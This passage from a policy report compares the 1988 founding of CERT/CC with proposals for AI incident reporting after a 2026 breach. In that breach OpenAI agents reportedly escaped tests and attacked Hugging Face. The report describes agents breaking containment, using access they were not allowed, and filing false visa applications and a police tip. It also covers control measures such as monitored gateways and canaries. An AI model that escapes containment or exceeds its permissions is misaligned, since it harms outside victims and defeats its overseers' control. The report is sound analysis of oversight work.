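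Under the draft, a company would have to report an incident even if its agent had treated a real target as part of a simulation: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

SAFE would also collect certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that these would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes a case in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. He also thought the usual way of reporting software vulnerabilities did not suit agents, because when a model uses access it should not have, there might be no patch to issue and no fixed pattern for other companies to look for.

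The exchange would look for failures that recur at several companies and recommend controls against them. It might also publish tests and detection rules that others could reuse. No single company or part of the industry would control its findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers. The drafters cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and confidential, as a model. An Nvidia executive compared the records of an agent's actions to a flight recorder, though in American aviation an agency other than NASA uses flight recorders to investigate accidents.

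OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models had caused the incidents, did not join the alliance. As the victim, Hugging Face could have reported the July attack to SAFE, but OpenAI held the fullest records of what its agents had done. Axios also points out that the draft contains no safe harbor, a legal protection for companies that volunteer damaging information. An Nvidia security executive said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

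The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced on 14 September that the Open Secure AI Alliance had joined it. That month the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. In October, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford was asked whether rivals would really share information. He conceded that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest, but said hundreds more were waiting for approval to join, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

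### The standards body planned by three companies

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They were modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry regulates itself. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body with the backing of the US government.

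The companies later decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to open the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that they first wanted federal oversight.

ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, gives the most detailed account of the body's duties in a Hindi-language report that draws on The Information's. The body would turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical standards and work with developers before they released new models. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it but had not decided whether it should test models itself.

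ETV Bharat does not mention incident reports among these duties. FINRA requires its members to report certain violations, so a body modeled closely on it might eventually do the same. For now, the plan mainly covers what companies should do before releasing a model.

### International proposals

On 13 October, more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests. The body would record every security incident in which containment failed and eventually make it public. One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said the scientists had consulted both AI and security experts, according to BetaKit. This proposal goes further than SAFE, which would publish preliminary accounts only where companies had no security or legal reason to withhold them. But somebody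 would first have to create the body and give it the power to demand reports. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" with similar tasks.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed starting smaller, with a pilot. He was speaking on 28 October at an online meeting that the leaders of Finland and Norway held with 22 countries and the European Commission. Willing countries and others would first agree on common categories of incidents and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. He wanted the pilot to include near misses that governments and businesses encountered as users, since most of the available safety information came from developers. According to The Straits Times, he preferred this to building "an elaborate new international architecture from the outset". He did not name an organization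 to run the pilot or set deadlines for reports.

In November, Canada, France and four other countries signed a declaration called the Paris call with ten AI companies. The companies promised early warnings and some independent testing of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The article adds that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the declaration. The United States and China had agreed in September to set up their own channel for AI incidents, as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports.

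Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the OpenAI incident in Australia, including one to consider requiring companies to report AI incidents to the authorities within fixed times. The prime minister also announced a new AI safety regulator.

### The American reporting process

On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence" in official documents. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, cited the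 visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if the incident affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

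A control incident originates in an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer or its data. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident even though the State Department said its systems had not been compromised. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies do not treat the trick as the main cause of a control incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its task.

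The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to meet their existing legal duties to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. NIST's AI center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, is responsible for NIST's part. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026), staff there were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

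Hoefer noted that a candid report could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as it helped other engineers. The task force took up this problem on 12 November. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. CNA's account of the meeting mentions protection only for critical industries such as banking and energy, so it is unclear whether AI developers would benefit. CNA also reported that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

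On 3 December the task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines concern controls inside each company, while Michael's process for reporting incidents was still being prepared when the task force met in November. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

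## Which founding conditions an AI incident community has

In Carnegie Mellon SEI's 2023 announcement of AISIRT, SEI director Paul Nielsen argued that AI needed a coordination center "to help engender trust". SEI had run one for the Internet since 1988. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommended that each AI developer put one clear owner in charge of incidents, borrow from computer security response teams, and involve other developers and government agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposed a single professional body to develop common definitions of incidents, joint response plans and forums for analysts across organizations. The two proposals follow the order of 1988 to 1990, when response teams formed before their association did.

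Chris Gibson, the chief executive of FIRST, wants AI companies to join the existing community. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*, he suggests letting them assign entries in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. This would help with the many software flaws that AI tools now find, but less with an AI agent that misuses access somebody gave it, because there may be no flaw to catalog.

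Other proposals would give an incident body more authority than FIRST has ever had. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers promptly notify a government agency of incidents. The agency could coordinate an emergency containment and examine the AI system afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also favors a government system, because it considers the existing public databases better suited to public accountability than to government use. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a "fusion center" for government and companies, because much of what governments know about hostile actors' plans for AI is classified.

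Classified intelligence would have helped little in July 2026 because no hostile state was involved. Authority matters more, since an agency could order a developer to shut down its agents, while FIRST could only ask. But an agency would not have known which company to give the order to until OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach, a week after the attack ended.

### The shock

The Morris worm visibly stopped people's computers, and it reached far more organizations than the July breach of Hugging Face. Almost nobody outside Hugging Face could have noticed the breach before the company announced it on 16 July. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it when it made the announcement.

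The breach nevertheless had the larger political effect. The draft of SAFE appeared two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, whereas DARPA announced CERT/CC nearly five weeks after the worm. OpenAI paused part of its training, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the breach when he called on the industry to slow down, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September the leaders of the European Union and 20 countries called for international oversight of the most advanced models, and 11 more countries joined later, The Straits Times reports.

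So many organizations responded that they produced competing plans. In 1988, one agency had both a design and the money to carry it out.

The people who investigated the two events also had different incentives. The programmers at Berkeley and MIT were victims of the worm, so they wanted to get rid of it and had little reason to hide what they learned. In July OpenAI was the source of the attack, so its staff had to investigate their own employer. AI has had a large enough shock to start an incident community, but developers have weaker reasons to be open with that community than the worm's victims had.

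### The number of actors

The Frontier Model Forum includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Six companies make 15 pairs, compared with 55 among the 11 founders of the CERT-System. Four of the six have said their AI hacked outside organizations, so even this small group includes the developers behind most of the best-known incidents.

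However, the Forum does not include Elon Musk's xAI, the startups, or many makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. When an agent built on such a model breaks into a computer, the records belong to whoever was running it, and the developer may never hear of the incident. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that by mid-2026 open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability.

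Chinese laboratories would be harder to include. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis did not explain how his proposed standards body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models. A voluntary forum would not need to compel them. But American companies also want to share information about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this by deceptive means, and it would be hard to plan a defense against those laboratories in a forum they belonged to.

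Many businesses and governments use AI without developing it. In Pethia and van Wyk's terms, they are user constituencies, and each developer resembles a team that specializes in one technology. The CERT-System began with many user teams and almost no technology teams. An AI forum that began with only the leading developers would have the opposite problem, because nobody in it would represent the hospital or agency where an agent had gone wrong.

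So few developers make closed models that they could found a forum quickly. The forum would need other members soon afterwards, especially organizations that run open models.

### Shared technical culture

Many people at the leading laboratories already know one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and scientists from 34 countries signed the October letter on containment. When Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay, the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed the same day. These ties resemble the old boy network, although rival chief executives may find it easier to endorse an essay than to exchange records.

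The programmers of 1988 also had the same source code, so a stranger at another university could read Keith Bostic's patch and check whether it worked. An engineer at Google cannot rerun OpenAI's agents to check an account of what went wrong, because the unreleased model and its logs are on OpenAI's computers. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the July breach because OpenAI gave them access.

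Security responders and AI researchers also have different habits. Responders usually look for an intruder, but *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. That figure predates today's agents, and the unintentional failures it covers include discrimination and user error, which a security team would rarely handle. NIST may therefore divide its new guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency warned that the usual stages of incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when an AI system is involved.

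According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISIRT dealt with the difference by putting network engineers and system administrators on the same team as machine-learning specialists. A shared reporting form can also help. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that researchers often did not know what to report or where, and that the groups receiving reports rarely passed them on. After consulting 49 experts, they built a form whose questions depend on earlier answers. It produces a standard, machine-readable report that the sender can give to several developers at once.

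People at the AI laboratories know one another, but the laboratories cannot easily check one another's work. CERT/CC used procedures to make up for the fact that people did not know one another. An AI forum would need procedures that give outsiders enough evidence to test a developer's explanation.

### Who could play DARPA's part

DARPA covered CERT/CC's early costs and did not compete with the sites that reported to the center. Money is less of a problem now, since AI developers could pay for a response team themselves. A sponsor that all of them would trust is harder to find.

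| Possible sponsor | What it has | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and the NSA | They already invite reports of control incidents, and NIST plans a community for exchanging lessons | They belong to a government that has forced a developer to withdraw models |
| Department of Defense | It funds the Software Engineering Institute and buys AI from several developers | It is a major customer and has a dispute with Anthropic |
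| UK's AI Security Institute | It tests models and has reported incidents itself | It needs access to models that foreign companies own |
| Linux Foundation | It hosts joint security projects | The leading developers have not joined SAFE |
| Developer-funded body | It would have money and expertise | Its funders would be reporting on themselves |

On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June. The company said the government had acted over a narrow way to bypass the models' safeguards. Hersman writes that trust between the government and the developers is low as a result. A company considering whether to tell NIST or the NSA about a near miss could reasonably fear losing a product over it, which is a stronger reason to be wary than universities had with the NSA in 1988.

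The Department of Defense could require reports through its contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that would give the department's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The Pentagon would be better informed, but it would be acting as a customer checking its suppliers. Britain's institute is more distant from the companies but has less control over its access to their models. The US government blocked American laboratories from giving it early access, and lifted the block only in October.

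A sponsor does not have to be a government or a company. AUSCERT's *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026 White Paper* (2026) draws on the experience of response teams that work independently of both and concludes that no single model fits every situation.

The Linux Foundation comes closest at present. In June it announced Akrites, a project to create a shared response team for flaws in open-source software, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both companies have thus accepted the foundation as host for work on other people's software, though they have not yet trusted it with reports on their own agents.

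TechCentral reports that Hassabis's original plan for a standards body would have given independent experts a majority on the board. The three companies' version could set useful standards without government oversight, but a victim like Hugging Face would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

### Whether there is a fix to share

Jacob Krell's doubt about patches is based on a real difference between programs and agents. Every copy of a program has the same flaw, so one patch protects them all. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that agent failures are often "behavioral and non-deterministic". An agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions, tools and what it encounters while working, and the agent may act differently the next time.

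If a developer retrains its model to behave better, other companies' models don't change, so a response team would have little to distribute after an incident except a warning.

But an agent inclined to break into a system also needs a way out of its test environment. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the October letter, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that basic measures, such as isolating the tests and reducing the agents' permissions, could have prevented some of the year's breaches. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both views imply that companies could have taken the same precautions.

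Many such precautions work whatever model the agent uses. The US agencies' October guidance, which The Vanguard USA summarizes, recommends letting an agent reach only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. It also recommends planting "canaries", bait that reveals when an agent has gone where it should not, and having a policy for shutting agents down if the monitoring fails. The tests and detection rules that SAFE might publish could be just as widely useful.

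Other companies can learn from an incident by testing their own agents for the same behavior, though a test gives less certainty than a patch. Suppose an agent crosses a boundary in one run out of 100. A company that runs the test 100 times has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of missing the behavior, and needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the company then runs 1,200 such agents, it should expect about 12 to cross the boundary. This assumes that the agents act independently. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July, so one that found a way out could have sent it to the others.

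Krell also overstates the contrast with the past. In 1988 many sites protected themselves from the Morris worm by renaming two programs, and most of CERT/CC's early cases came from weak passwords and patches nobody had installed. Modern security teams also act before a patch exists. Infosecurity Magazine reports that members of Athena, a coalition for repairing open-source software, can block attacks at the network level while a patch is being prepared.

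Krell is right that nobody can send out a correction to an agent's judgment the way Berkeley sent out its sendmail patch. An AI response team could still send out controls and tests, which is enough to make a team useful. But each recipient would have to adapt them to its own systems, and a more capable agent might bypass a control that had stopped an earlier one.

### The cost of disclosure

A detailed incident report can show competitors how a developer trains and tests its models, and it can give evidence to anyone whose computers the agents entered. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets, liability and private lawsuits among the risks for companies that agree to slow development, and sharing incident records could raise the same problems.

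Congress may add to the pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both houses in November, have signaled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. This could make managers more careful about what they put in a report, but also more afraid of being caught keeping an incident quiet.

Companies have complained most about antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that limit competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the agencies had still issued no replacement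 after a public consultation closed in May 2026.

The article in Just Security argues that company lawyers are unwilling to let researchers call their counterparts elsewhere without clearer rules. Its best evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. But a joint defense against foreign competitors raises harder questions than an exchange of incident reports, and the Forum's members had already agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities. The people who wrote the article also advised on the bill it recommends as the solution.

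Antitrust officials have been skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect established companies from new rivals. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust work at the Justice Department under the previous administration, said the law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports both remarks, distinguishes incident reports, which resemble the technical warnings that security teams already exchange, from agreements about when to release a model, which affect competition directly. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has also said the company needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss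 AI Safety*.

AI Central raises a more serious objection to cooperation in general. A company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. That is a good reason to watch the planned standards body closely, but writing an incident report about an AI agent gives the writer no such influence.

Antitrust law is therefore probably a small legal obstacle to incident reports but a larger practical one, because a cautious lawyer can stop a conversation that a court would allow. Cybersecurity had the same problem. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not block the sharing of threat information, and Congress still passed a law the next year to settle the matter.

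The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would do something similar for AI. It would let companies exchange information in good faith about several listed risks, including the risk that an AI system substantially reduces people's ability to control or contain it. That risk would probably cover the July breach. To get the protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted almost entirely for security reasons. A company that received information would need internal controls against using it for anything else.

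The bill protects companies only from antitrust claims. If a report revealed a break-in, a victim could still sue over it and a regulator could still act on it. Senator Schiff's office (2026) quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Once the bill passed, fear of antitrust claims could no longer explain a company's silence.

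The 2015 cybersecurity law offers some protection from liability, but it covers technical information about cyber threats and defenses against them. An agent's attack on another company may produce such information, but a false tip to the police probably would not. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had voted to extend the law beyond December, through 2035, as part of the annual defense bill, which was stalled in the Senate at the start of November.

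A company has less reason to stay silent about an incident when the victim can disclose it first, as Hugging Face did. A legal duty to report could also make disclosure less harmful to each company, because its competitors would have to report too. Even so, AI companies risk more by disclosing incidents than universities and government laboratories did in 1988. New laws could reduce the risk of lawsuits, but customers and rivals would still read what a company admitted.

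### The Hugging Face breach under the CERT-System's plan

Under Pethia and van Wyk's plan, Hugging Face would first have reported the intrusion to a response team that served companies like it. If that team had existed in July, it could have kept the company's name confidential and asked the other members whether they had seen the same methods or network addresses. CERT/CC similarly used evidence from one site to warn others.

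The question would also have reached the AI developers, and OpenAI could have searched its own records and might have identified the source before 20 July. The gain could have been small, since Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI a reason to look, and identifying the source still took four more days. But a private query could have started the search earlier and included more technical detail. Hugging Face did not publish its technical timeline until 27 July, according to Lau and colleagues.

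Next, the user team would have sent specialists a copy of the attacking program. This worked for the WANK worm, because every infected computer had a copy that an engineer could take apart. Hugging Face had traces of what the agents did on its servers, but the models that directed them were at OpenAI. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight, so outsiders could not have tried to reproduce the attack with a public product.

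The specialists on OpenAI's models worked for OpenAI, just as the specialists on VMS worked for Digital. But OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, whereas Digital had not released the WANK worm. The plan assumed that the attacker would be outside the association, and it had no rule for a member whose systems had attacked another member. If Hugging Face's team had marked its report for response teams only, OpenAI would have been among the readers before anyone had identified it as the source of the attack. Once OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, FIRST's 1992 rules would have let it decide who could see its records. The other members could have expelled OpenAI for failing to cooperate, but that would not have given them the records.

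An AI forum would therefore need an outside investigator at this point. METR and Redwood Research investigated the actual case, but their findings came 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. A standing agreement could have settled their access in advance and perhaps saved some of that time.

The forum could have sent out a first advisory sooner. Companies that host models would have needed to know how the agents got in, and developers would have needed a reminder to check whether their tests could reach the internet. Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that its tests could. Customers of the technology company Modal were another possible audience, since Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agent had also compromised one of them.

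No part of this procedure would have stopped the attack. In 1988 each site could kill the worm on its own machines, whereas Hugging Face could block the agents but not shut them down at OpenAI. The attack also lasted only three days, so even a response as quick as CIAC's to the WANK worm would have come too late.
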